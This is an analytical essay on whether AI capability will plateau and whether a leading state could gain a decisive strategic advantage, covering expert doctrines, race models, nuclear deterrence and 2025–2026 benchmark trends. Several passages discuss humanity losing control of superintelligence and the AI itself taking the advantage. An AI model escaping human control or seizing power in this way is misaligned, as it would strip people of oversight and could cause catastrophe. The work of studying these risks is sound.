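# Expectations about AI's capability ceiling and the prospect of decisive strategic advantage

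## What are a capability ceiling and a decisive strategic advantage?

A capability ceiling is a level that the abilities of artificial intelligence (AI) do not pass, either permanently or for a long time. A decisive strategic advantage (DSA) is enough superiority for one actor to completely dominate the world if it chooses. People who study AI and international security discuss the two together because someone's expectations about the ceiling largely determine their views about a DSA. If AI levels off as a powerful but limited technology, the leading country will be richer and better armed than its rivals, but they will probably still be able to defend themselves. If AI goes far beyond human ability, the leader might be able to disarm everyone else.

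### AGI, superintelligence, compute and automated research

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across a wide variety of tasks, but definitions differ in how much they require. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND, require a system to do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set a much stricter standard, requiring a system to be at least as good as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. A system could meet the RAND definition and still fall short of the other for years. Some disagreements about whether AGI is near are therefore about what the term means, though Sarma and colleagues found that much disagreement remains even when people agree on a definition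 and look at the same data.

Superintelligence (ASI) is AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), instead uses the threshold of a system more capable than large organisations of humans. That comparison is more useful for questions of war and power, because a state's opponent is another state, with its ministries and laboratories, rather than an individual.

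Compute is the computing power that developers use to train AI, run it and test research ideas. Genewein and colleagues multiply three of the sources of its growth. Each year, better hardware gives about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar, spending on hardware grows by a factor of about 2.5, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of about 3. The product is 11.25, which they round down to tenfold yearly growth in "effective compute". Because better algorithms are purely a software gain, they raise effective compute even if nobody builds another chip.

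Automated AI research means AI systems doing most or all of the work of improving AI. It matters here because human researchers are scarce and slow to train. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025), a survey of expert opinion, describes the expectation that progress would speed up dramatically once human skill no longer limited it.

### Three meanings of "AI will plateau"

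Someone who predicts a plateau may mean a limit on what AI can do, a limit on how fast it improves, or a limit on its effects in the world. Sarma and colleagues rightly treat these as separate points of dispute, because any one of the limits can hold without the others.

*Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015) quotes an early argument for a limit on ability from the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. Bengio suggested that AI research might hit a wall of exponentially growing complexity, and that human intelligence may face the same wall, which could explain why whales and elephants are not superintelligent despite their bigger brains. Computers might then become as smart as people, with quicker access to more knowledge, but no smarter. Bengio offered this as an informed guess.

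The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes more recent scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. In one, "Progress stalls", AI systems in 2030 quickly do tasks that take people hours, but they remain unreliable and need humans for prompting, context and review. The possible causes include diminishing returns from larger training runs, a shortage of computing resources, a lack of new algorithms and a sharp fall in investment. These are different kinds of ceiling, since a fall in investment could stop progress for ten years and then reverse, while a limit imposed by complexity would remain. Any plateau will be higher than the one in this scenario, because Genewein and colleagues already list among AI's achievements a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow and the rewriting of a 500,000-line program in under two weeks.

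If AI reached its capability ceiling today, its effects would keep growing and could still greatly change how people work, because the same tasks would keep getting cheaper. Genewein and colleagues estimate that hardware and software improvements together cut the computing cost of a fixed AI task at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion now would cost about $250,000 in six years and a little under $1,000 in ten. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) similarly concludes that scientific output would probably keep rising for a while after capability stopped improving.

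A limit on the speed of progress is different from a ceiling. If each equal step in ability takes ten times more effective compute than the last, and effective compute grows tenfold a year, AI gains one step a year indefinitely. There is no ceiling in this case, but progress never accelerates, and a country one year behind stays one step behind. Progress can also accelerate sharply and then flatten at a ceiling set by physical or practical limits, tracing an S-shaped curve. During the steep part of the curve, it would be hard to tell how high the ceiling was.

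AI's effects can also lag far behind its abilities. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI experts when machines would outperform humans at every task and, separately, when all human labour would be fully automated. Sarma and colleagues report median answers of 2047 and 2116. Forecasters have since moved their dates much earlier, and small changes in wording can shift such answers by ten to fifteen years, but wording alone can't explain a gap of 69 years. The respondents evidently saw building a capable machine and putting it to use everywhere as different achievements. However, a government could use a very able system in a few secret programmes long before the wider economy had absorbed it, so slow effects in general are weaker reassurance about military power than a low ceiling would be.

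### Bostrom's concept

The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the term "decisive strategic advantage" in the book *Superintelligence* (2014). He defined it as technological and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination", and asked whether a single AI project could get far enough ahead of the others to obtain it. The advantage might go to the company or government running the project, or to the AI itself. Later writers have mostly considered the United States and China as candidates. Bostrom also distinguished having the advantage from using it, since a human organisation might hold back out of caution, moral scruples or fear of the losses involved.

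EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, a reference entry on a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, notes that whether a technology gives its owner such an advantage depends on the era and the opponents. A technology that could have been used to conquer the world in the year 1000 might achieve little now. The entry adds that domination may be much harder to achieve than destruction. Several states today could devastate any country with nuclear weapons, but none of them can dictate to the others.

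Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, use an even stricter definition, in which the holder gets its preferred outcome "across all levers of power" and can keep that position indefinitely. Two years of overwhelming superiority would meet Bostrom's definition if the leader could conquer the world in that time, but would meet the stricter one only if the position then lasted.

An ordinary military lead, even a huge one, falls well short of either version. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, gives the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq as cases where a far stronger power failed to get the political result it wanted. Iraq fits least well, since the United States did remove the government it set out to remove but could not control what followed. Technological leads have also tended to belong to several countries at once. AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff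 can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* notes that the Industrial Revolution concentrated power in a few nations, but there were always several, and they kept each other in check.

The hardest historical case is the American monopoly on nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1949. Readers of Bostrom's book argued about it in Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online reading group. One thought the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities while it built more bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few cities would more likely have led it to send troops across the rest of Europe. The reply seems stronger for the period when the American stockpile was small, so the monopoly did not obviously amount to a DSA.

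"Decisive military advantage" is narrower than a DSA. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, use it for the superiority that a state with superintelligence might have over the armed forces of states without it. They say the leap in military capability must be extremely rapid, or other states will keep up, and must defeat existing deterrents, above all the threat of nuclear retaliation. A state could meet both conditions and still lack a DSA if it could win any war but could not govern afterwards or prevent new rivals from rising. A DSA could also rest partly on wealth or persuasion, since Bostrom's definition includes "other advantages". Writers often blur the two terms. For example, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicts in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a part of *Situational Awareness*, that superintelligence will bring "a decisive economic and military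 advantage", which covers more than the armed forces but does not explicitly include world domination.

### The chain of conditions

The worry that AI could give one state a DSA usually rests on five conditions, each of which presupposes the ones above it.

1. *AI passes some critical level.* In most versions this is the level at which AI can do AI research. A ceiling below it ends the argument here.
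2. *Progress then accelerates.* AI builds better AI, which speeds up the next round. Grace doubted this early on, as Brundage reports, having found surprisingly little evidence that more effort reliably brings faster technological progress.
3. *The leader's gap grows.* Followers must fail to catch up by copying, stealing or inventing the same things. The economist Robin Hanson objected, again in Brundage's account, that intelligence consists of many separate skills with "no one place to improve it", so that one project could hardly outrun the rest of the world.
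4. *The gap converts into military dominance.* Better software has to become weapons, defences or cyberattacks that rivals cannot withstand.
5. *The leader can use its dominance before others respond.* Rivals who see it coming may steal the technology or sabotage the project, and some may consider a preventive attack.

An example from Bostrom shows how the gap in ability between two AI projects can become vast even when the leader's head start stays the same. Suppose a project needs nine months to get from human level to the point where the AI does most of its own improving, and another three months to reach superintelligence. A rival starts the same process six months later. When the leader reaches superintelligence, the rival is still three months away from the point where its AI does most of its own improving.

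It is unclear how large a lead in capability would confer a DSA. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that no single step in capability may be enough, so the leader would have to be many steps ahead. In the 2014 reading group, the AI researcher Paul Christiano made a rough estimate for a team with a billion-dollar budget. If its productivity rose a thousandfold, the team would still be smaller than the world's militaries, and a ten-thousandfold rise would give it only a modest fraction of world output. A superpower starts with far more resources and would need a much smaller multiple. Christiano agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability would bring a DSA, especially if they took the world by surprise. Without such changes, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

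Some arithmetic makes the role of the ceiling plain. Let $p_1$ be the probability that AI passes the critical level, and let each later $p$ be the probability of that condition given that all the earlier ones hold. The probability of the whole chain is then

$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times p_3 \times p_4 \times p_5$$

The following numbers are invented for illustration. Someone who gives each of the five conditions a probability of 0.8 gets $0.8^5$, or about 0.33. Someone who expects a low ceiling, and so lowers only the first number to 0.2, gets $0.2 \times 0.8^4$, or about 0.08. The second estimate is a quarter of the first, even though the two people agree about weapons and strategy.

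Cutting any other single number to 0.2 would have the same effect on the product. But a belief about the ceiling directly sets the first number and tends to move the others in the same direction. A person who thinks AI might barely pass the critical level and then stop improving will also doubt that progress accelerates for long or that the leader gets far ahead. With 0.2 for the first condition and 0.5 for each of the others, the product is about 0.01.

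Such calculations can mislead because a long chain of conditions makes almost anything look improbable, and an author who wanted a lower figure could split one condition into three. The chain also covers only one route to a DSA. The AI Impacts essay argues that a DSA could arise without a sudden takeoff, in which case the total probability is higher than the product of the chain's probabilities.

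### What is true and what leaders believe

Governments act on their own estimates of these five conditions, which may differ from the true probabilities. If the true probability that all five hold were 0.08 and a rival's leaders put it at 0.33, they would prepare for 0.33. Patell and Guest build their paper on this point. They think it far from clear that AI could ever confer a DSA, but hold that other states might still take extreme preventive action if American AI development looked threatening enough. They point out that a rival may doubt three things: that a DSA is possible, that the United States is on course to get one, and that it would use one to destroy the rival's independence. Reassurance on any of these could lower the danger, regardless of the technical facts.

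Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that unfounded fears of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis, but they also expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. That complacency might keep the peace for a time, but it would leave a government unprepared if the sceptics were wrong about AI's capability ceiling.

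Outsiders may also misjudge who controls the technology. DeepMind's program AlphaGo could only play the board game Go. Yet when it reached superhuman strength, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power, according to a study that Patell and Guest quote.

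## How does the expected ceiling change the argument about decisive advantage?

Expert predictions about AI and power mostly fit one of three "doctrines", according to Amadori and colleagues. In the dominance doctrine, the first actor to build superintelligence gains a decisive strategic advantage (DSA). In the extinction doctrine, humanity probably loses control of superintelligence, whoever builds it, and dies out or permanently loses its power over events. In the replacement doctrine, AI takes over much or nearly all of the work people now do, but separate states and a recognisable economy survive, so nobody gains a DSA.

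People who hold the dominance doctrine and people who hold the extinction doctrine both think that superintelligence is possible, may well arrive within a few years, and that nothing below it will stop progress for long. The two groups disagree about whether anyone can control it. Many people who hold the replacement doctrine expect a lower ceiling or a slower climb. Amadori and colleagues quote the AI researcher Yann LeCun as saying that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, cannot reach AGI. Another researcher, François Chollet, said that scaling up current methods would keep paying off commercially without leading to AGI.

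### If there is no ceiling

The dominance doctrine rests on the expectation that the whole chain of conditions for a DSA will hold, starting with AI that does most AI research. In this scenario, the leader uses its growing lead to develop weapons and defences until it can disarm its rivals with little loss to itself. It then shuts down every other AI programme, which makes its position permanent. A ceiling on AI capability at any stage might let the others catch up before the leader had finished.

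Aschenbrenner makes this case most directly in *Situational Awareness*, where he predicts that superintelligence will compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compares the result to the 1991 Gulf War, when a US-led coalition that was 20 to 30 years ahead in technology lost 292 people and killed 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqi soldiers. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, even against a country with nuclear weapons, and that a lead of months might be enough if AI improved very quickly.

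The height of the ceiling matters because it limits how much AI can speed up military research. Suppose AI lets a country do $k$ years' worth of today's military research in each calendar year, and a rival gets equally good AI $L$ years later. By then the leader has gained an extra lead, measured in years of today's research, of

$$(k-1) \times L$$

Aschenbrenner's century in a decade implies that $k$ is at least 10. A two-year head start is then worth 18 years of research and a three-year head start 27 years, which is close to the gap in the Gulf War. If AI levels off where $k$ is only 2, a two-year head start is worth two years, and great powers routinely have gaps of that size between them. A ceiling also stops the lead from growing once the rival's AI catches up, whereas without one the leader's $k$ keeps rising ahead of the rival's and the gap keeps widening. The formula probably overstates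 the lead in either case, because shipyards and test ranges won't speed up as much as design work does.

OpenAI considers the same tenfold pace in a February 2026 paper on international security. At that pace, by the time the last of twelve planned Columbia-class missile submarines first deployed, science would be fifty years beyond the level planners expect at the end of that submarine's service life. OpenAI uses such scenarios to identify what policymakers need to prepare for, without predicting where AI's abilities will end up.

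Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, also argues conditionally. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), he writes that if AI keeps improving with added computing power for another year or two, the likely result is "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He called continued exponential progress "not certain" in an earlier essay, quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). But he thinks such a "country" may be the most serious threat to national security in a century, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Fortune*.

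Amodei is less clearly a believer in a DSA than Aschenbrenner. In essays that Amadori and colleagues quote, he hopes democracies can turn their superiority in AI into a "durable advantage", perhaps even an "eternal 1991". That comparison suggests something weaker than complete world domination. The United States had no equal in 1991, but it could not have conquered Russia or China, both of which had nuclear weapons.

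Politicians have adopted some of this language. *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) quotes President Trump telling the United Nations in September 2026 that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins. It is hard to know how much of the underlying argument Trump accepts, since a politician could say the same about any important industry.

People who hold the extinction doctrine accept most of the reasoning about rapid progress but think the winner of the race would gain nothing. If nobody can control a superintelligence, the advantage belongs to the AI, whichever country built it. Estimates of this danger vary widely, even among people who expect similar abilities. Amadori and colleagues report that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, puts the chance of catastrophe above 95%, while Amodei puts it at 10–25%, a figure that includes deliberate misuse. Two people who both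 expect no ceiling can therefore disagree about whether a state will ever hold a DSA.

### If AI levels off

If AI stopped improving at roughly its present level, rivals would catch up with the leader, because they would know what was possible and could copy, buy or steal it. *The Great AI Game*, a study by oiip, an Austrian institute for international affairs, describes how freely available models have repeatedly closed the gap to the best ones within months, which gives second-tier states AI good enough for most strategic purposes. AI would also never do most AI research, so the leader's advantage would not grow by itself, and a decisive strategic advantage would barely figure in the discussion.

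If AI progress is limited, the remaining competition is over who makes the best use of AI. Diffusion, the spread of a technology into practical use, then matters more than having the best model. Jake Sullivan, a former US national security adviser, and Tal Feldman reach this conclusion in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*.

The same holds for a plateau around human level, as the Center for a New American Security argues in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026). The study assumes that AGI exists or soon will, and still finds that it would not automatically bring dominance. A state would have to find valuable tasks that AGI could do more cheaply than the alternatives. The study lists five ways in which AGI could shift power between the United States and China: faster economic growth, influence over the world's information, new military capabilities, accidents or loss of control, and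 political effects. Some of these could easily weaken the country that built AGI first.

Industrial strength and market share also matter, and the ceiling determines whether a country's strategy makes sense. According to Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, the United States had about 75% of the world's performance in large clusters of AI chips in May 2025, and China had 15%. Middle powers such as Japan, India and the European Union hope to specialise in one part of the industry, such as chips or data centres, and to profit from spreading AI through their economies. That plan is reasonable if AI levels off, but Segal expects that they will never catch up if AI learns to improve itself rapidly. Chatham House, the British policy institute, sees an opportunity for smaller countries in rising defence spending, which could help their AI companies grow and gain market share.

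Military adoption would also matter more if AI levelled off, because armed forces would be using similar systems with different degrees of skill. RAND's *For Geopolitics, What AI Can't Do Will Be as Important* (2025) describes how the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after its crew made mistakes with a badly designed display, even though the ship's combat system was among the most advanced in the world. RAND's suggestion that human-level AI may be decades away already looks badly dated, but crew mistakes and poor displays would still be a problem for any AI that works through people.

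Lasting superiority would still be possible under a plateau, though it would arrive slowly. In a separate study, RAND modelled competing blocs by how advanced their AI is, how widely they use it, and how much hardware and capital they have. In some simulations the blocs converged, while in others one bloc gained what the researchers call a decisive economic advantage, sometimes without AI that speeds up AI research. That bloc earned money from widespread use of AI and invested it in more AI, so its early lead compounded. Rivals would have far longer to respond to this than to a sudden leap in capability.

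### Rapid progress with slow institutions

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan sort opinions by how seriously people take AI's potential to transform society and how seriously they take the bottlenecks between a capable AI and its effects. People who take only the potential seriously expect superintelligence to overcome the bottlenecks. People who take only the bottlenecks seriously tend to defend existing institutions and want AI to fit around them. Kapoor and colleagues take both seriously and reject the choice between a low ceiling and a world remade by superintelligence. They expect AI to keep improving quickly but think the pace of transformation will depend more on how fast people and organisations change.

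In their example from medicine, AI may design new drugs very quickly, but clinical trials take years. They ask how regulators could make trials faster without making them less safe, rather than treating the delay as a reason to dismiss AI.

The same reasoning implies that a country with brilliant AI must still build and test prototypes, manufacture the weapons and train its forces. Slow institutions therefore keep $k$ low in the formula above, however capable the AI becomes, and the country might not gain a DSA even if AI has no ceiling.

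Narayanan and Kapoor presented an earlier version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), where "normal" technologies include electricity and the internet. The view never depended on AI levelling off. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor warned in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that readers won over by the disappointment might have misunderstood the thesis. Rapid AI progress is therefore weak evidence against their view. It would be stronger evidence if very capable AI began to transform slow, heavily regulated organisations within months.

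The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, thinks the dispute comes down to whether AI will eventually do everything a person can do, including managing other AIs. If it does, AI could replace slow human organisations as well as the people in them. This is a good reply where the delay comes from meetings, paperwork and a shortage of skilled staff, but a poor one where the delay is physical, because replacing an organisation does not speed up a patient's response to a drug or the pouring of concrete for a factory.

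The bottleneck argument about military power is strongest for ships, missiles and aircraft. It is much weaker for cyberattacks, which a small secret unit could carry out without a factory.

### Problems with the three doctrines

The replacement doctrine contains two different reasons for doubting that anyone will get a DSA. LeCun thinks current AI can't become capable enough, while Kapoor and colleagues think even very capable AI would change institutions slowly. Further rapid progress would undermine LeCun's reason but not the other, so we have to separate them to know how new evidence should change the argument about a DSA.

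Many experts also fit more than one doctrine, as Amadori and colleagues admit. They cite Amodei in support of all three. He wants democracies to turn a lead in AI into a durable advantage, he sees a substantial risk of catastrophe, and his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes faster science and widespread automation in a world that still has states and an economy. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has likewise predicted AGI within a few years and described a future in which governments tax companies and distribute the proceeds to citizens.

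Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) fit even less well. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, they expect superintelligence, compare a state that alone had it to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs, and think that people who started a full-speed loop of AI improving AI would probably lose control of it. But they also expect rivals to sabotage any state that tries to dominate through AI. They can therefore believe both that superintelligence would give a state a DSA and that no state will get one.

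AI 2040's *Plan A* combines the doctrines differently. Its authors expect AI to become extremely capable, and want governments to make sure that nobody is far enough ahead to dominate when it does. Their earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, predicted that the current race would end in extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. In *Plan A*, governments delay superintelligence until 2040, make all AI research public and let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders.

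### Modelling rapid progress and a plateau

Amadori, Behrens, Alfour and Miotti went on to ask what states would do under different assumptions about progress. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) is mostly about rapid progress. It assumes that AI automates the main bottlenecks in AI research, that the resulting AI can provide overwhelming military power, and that no international agreement prevents its development. The authors infer from this that a single factor, how good a country's strongest AI is at AI research, will drive every strategically important capability. In this scenario, superpowers race to superintelligence, and the race ends in one of three ways.

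- One superpower achieves permanent global dominance.
- A superpower that is losing attacks while it still can, and starts a major war.
- People lose control of the AI, and humanity dies out or permanently loses power.

The attack becomes likely if progress is easy to predict or if the leader fails to hide how far it has got, because the losing side can then see that it has one last chance.

Middle powers do badly in all three cases. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could slow the race by withholding equipment and chips, but the authors expect the superpowers to replace these suppliers within a few years. A middle power with nuclear weapons could threaten to use them against a dangerous AI programme, but it would be hard to say exactly what would trigger their use, and carrying out the threat would be suicidal. The remaining option, which the authors call a "Vassal's Wager", is to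 ally with one superpower and hope that it wins the race, keeps control of its AI, avoids a war and afterwards respects its ally's independence.

The authors decline to make detailed forecasts for the case where AI levels off before it can automate AI research. They think the outcome of rapid progress should be easier to forecast because it would depend almost entirely on who has access to the best AI, whereas after a plateau many factors would matter. This is partly right. If one country had superintelligence, a forecaster would hardly need to study each middle power's army and economy to conclude that none of them could resist.

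But the model does not show whether to expect a single ruling superpower, a great-power war or human extinction. These outcomes are so different that a forecaster who can't choose between them hasn't predicted very much. A plateau allows many more outcomes, but most of them resemble the present. A forecaster could fairly safely predict, for example, that the United States and China would still be the two leading AI powers five years later.

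The supposed single factor also doesn't determine which of the three outcomes occurs. Whether a war starts depends partly on secrecy, spying and how leaders interpret what their spies find. *Intelligence Rising* is a series of war games about an AI race. The organisers' paper, *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), reports that very strong safety work frequently came to nothing because states that were behind started a conflict to prevent a rival's permanent dominance. Players risk nothing by starting an imaginary war, so the games can't show how often real governments would attack, but they do show how an outcome can depend on something other than the quality of the AI.

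Rapid progress also doesn't guarantee that the leader's relative advantage grows. If two countries' AI systems both double in research ability every six months, a leader that is a year ahead always has AI four times as good as its rival's. The ratio grows only if the leader's doublings come faster and faster. Amadori and colleagues' conclusion that even a small lead becomes insurmountable depends on this stronger kind of acceleration. A successful theft could also shrink the ratio overnight.

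Outcomes other than the three listed are also possible. Two superpowers might reach superintelligence at nearly the same time and deter each other. CNAS treats a world in which both the United States and China have AGI as a separate phase, with its own dangers and choices. RAND has sketched eight possible worlds with AGI. They differ largely in how centralised AGI development is, and a country's skill at AI research does not determine that.

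States might also agree to stop. The model excludes this by assumption, but *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) presents another formal model, in which a moratorium on superintelligence need not go against a superpower's self-interest. Aschenbrenner calls hopes for such a treaty fanciful, because each side would be tempted to break out of it and would fear that the other was about to. The two positions are compatible, since a state might prefer a moratorium that everyone obeyed but refuse to sign one it could not verify.

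### How a plateau could still upset nuclear deterrence

Amadori and colleagues do not regard a plateau as safe. They warn that automation could concentrate power by putting unprecedented numbers of people out of work, that persuasive AI could manipulate voters on a massive scale, and that weaker AI could still provide disruptive military capabilities. Some of these capabilities could break mutual assured destruction, the situation in which each nuclear power knows that attacking another would bring about its own destruction.

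Mutual assured destruction depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a first attack. Countries protect that ability mainly by hiding missiles in submarines or moving them on trucks. Finding them means picking out faint signals in huge amounts of sensor data, and a system could be superb at this without being able to write a good research paper. Aschenbrenner presents tracking submarines as something superintelligence would make possible. A much narrower system might be enough if the sensors were good, though nobody has shown that it would be.

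This possibility also makes the model's two cases harder to separate. In the plateau case, AI stops short of deciding a conflict between superpowers. Yet a state that could reliably destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons would have gone a long way towards deciding one. It is clearer to define the plateau by whether AI can automate AI research, and to treat the threat to nuclear forces as a separate question. AI could level off before it can automate AI research and still be good enough to find a rival's submarines.

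If both sides then acquired the same tools, deterrence might become even less stable. Each could hope to destroy the other's weapons by striking first, and would know that the other hoped the same. A plateau would at least give them time to build quieter submarines, more decoys or more missiles, because search systems would no longer be getting much better. Without a ceiling, a new submarine that takes ten years to build might already be easy to find by the time it was launched.

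## Does recent progress show signs of a ceiling?

In November 2024, Reuters, Bloomberg and other news organisations reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were gaining less than they had hoped from larger training runs. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in a large collection of text. For about a decade, most progress had come from giving this stage more data and compute. Many people concluded that AI progress had stalled.

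Pretraining may well have been bringing smaller gains, but companies had found another use for compute. In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model it had trained by rewarding step-by-step reasoning that led to correct answers. Reasoning models drove much of the progress over the next year.

Claims that AI progress had hit a wall returned in August 2025, when GPT-5 disappointed many users, but the best-known measure of progress gave them little support. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of software task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical critique that refits METR's data, puts GPT-4's horizon at four minutes. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, the AI safety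 researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) estimated that the leading horizon had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer run. By these estimates progress was speeding up, though it fell short of the most optimistic expectations. Greenblatt had thought an eight-hour horizon possible by that August, but no model came close.

### The OECD's four scenarios

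*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) presents the four OECD scenarios that include "Progress stalls". It gives a rough forecast of the time horizon under each scenario. The time horizon was about two hours in October 2025, when the paper's evidence gathering ended.

| Scenario | Assumption about task length | Software task in mid-2030 | Historical parallel |
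|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Doubles once more, then stops | 4 hours | Airliner speeds, flat since about 1960 |
| Progress slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Keeps doubling at the 2025 rate | 24 days | Moore's law in computer chips |
| Progress accelerates | Each doubling comes 10% faster than the last | More than a month | The falling cost of DNA sequencing |

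Two hours doubled every seven months until mid-2030 comes to more than 500 hours, so the 24 days must be 24-hour days. They would equal about 14 weeks of full-time work.

Progress could stall, since larger training runs already bring smaller gains than developers expected, and training in reasoning may not help much outside mathematics and coding. Companies could expand reasoning training very quickly only while it used a small part of their compute, a phase that Hobbs and colleagues expected to end around 2026. But larger training runs still improve models, and researchers have kept finding better algorithms.

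Progress might slow because each generation of GPT models has used about a hundred times more compute than the last, so each further step is far more expensive. The easiest improvements may also be gone. But better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given result, and analysts expected the five biggest-spending American companies to invest $736 billion in 2025 and 2026.

If progress continues, it will probably be because companies can keep scaling. Hobbs and colleagues cite estimates that electricity will not seriously limit training runs until about 2030, by which time a run could use 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4. The main doubt is whether scaling can fix weaknesses such as the inability to keep learning after training, or whether that requires a new idea. In the accelerating scenario, AI also helps substantially in developing better AI, though shortages of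 compute for experiments could limit the benefit.

The experts the OECD consulted mostly expected something between slowing and continuing progress, but all of them considered a wide range of outcomes plausible. Hobbs and colleagues gave no probabilities. Their scenarios run from a plateau to superintelligence and can hardly all be wrong, so they are more useful for planning than for prediction. The stalling scenario did make a definite claim, but models surpassed it within months. The writer Benjamin Todd (2026) notes in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that by April 2026 models had reached a horizon of three hours at the stricter standard of 80% success. A model's horizon at 50% success is usually several times longer, so the 50% horizon was almost certainly well past four hours.

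### Fitting an S-curve to the data

The most careful argument for a plateau came from three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, took METR's results for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025, and asked whether an S-curve would fit them as well as METR's exponential. If $h$ is the time horizon, $t$ is the release date and $C$ is the ceiling, the two curves are

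$$h = e^{a+bt} \qquad \text{and} \qquad h = \frac{C}{1+e^{-(a+bt)}}$$

While $h$ is far below $C$, the second curve is almost exactly an exponential too. Its proportional growth rate is

$$\frac{1}{h}\frac{dh}{dt} = b\left(1-\frac{h}{C}\right)$$

At 1% of the ceiling, growth has lost only 1% of its original speed, and at 10% it has lost 10%. Measurement errors easily hide a difference that small. The curves clearly separate only around the bend, where $h$ is half of $C$ and growth has lost half its speed. Until then, a wide range of ceilings fits the data about equally well.

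METR had tried an S-curve and put the bend far in the future, while Ge and colleagues put it at 6 June 2025, which had already passed. Part of the difference probably comes from how they measured errors. METR fitted its exponential to the logarithm of the horizon, so a model with a horizon of seconds counted as much as one with a horizon of hours. Ge and colleagues fitted the horizon itself, so the few models with the longest horizons largely determined the curve. Their S-curve had an average squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, but they acknowledge that the comparison is unfair because the two curves were fitted differently.

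The curve bends at half its ceiling. The best models had a horizon of about two hours in October 2025, so a bend in June 2025 implies a ceiling of four hours at most. By April 2026, two months after the paper appeared, models had almost certainly passed that ceiling. METR had moved to a new version of its tests, so the numbers are not perfectly comparable, but the change is unlikely to account for the difference.

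Ge and colleagues' second model has held up longer. It treats an AI system's ability as the product of two technologies, pretraining and reasoning, each with its own S-curve. The fitted curves bend in November 2024 for pretraining and in June 2026 for reasoning. The model's forecasts nearly match METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flatten, so only data from the past few months can test it.

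Those months do not look like a plateau. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November, above the earlier trend for reasoning models. The index differs from METR's time horizon, so it tests the forecasting model only indirectly, but the two measures should not diverge for long.

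Ge and colleagues meant to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile, and did not claim to have proved a plateau. They reasonably argue that if several technologies multiply each other's effects and each eventually flattens, total progress can look smooth until the last one flattens, then stop unless someone invents another. Extending the straight line on METR's chart therefore assumes that new inventions will keep coming. But in the simplified model they use to prove this, the proportional growth rate can only fall. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, put the current doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months, down from about seven. For growth to speed up like this, something must have been raising the growth rate faster than the exhaustion of older methods was lowering it.

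### Benchmarks and open problems in 2026

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out the rules of unfamiliar, game-like environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment, but the leading models scored under 1%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% in September, according to the newsletter Latent Space, and GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% in November.

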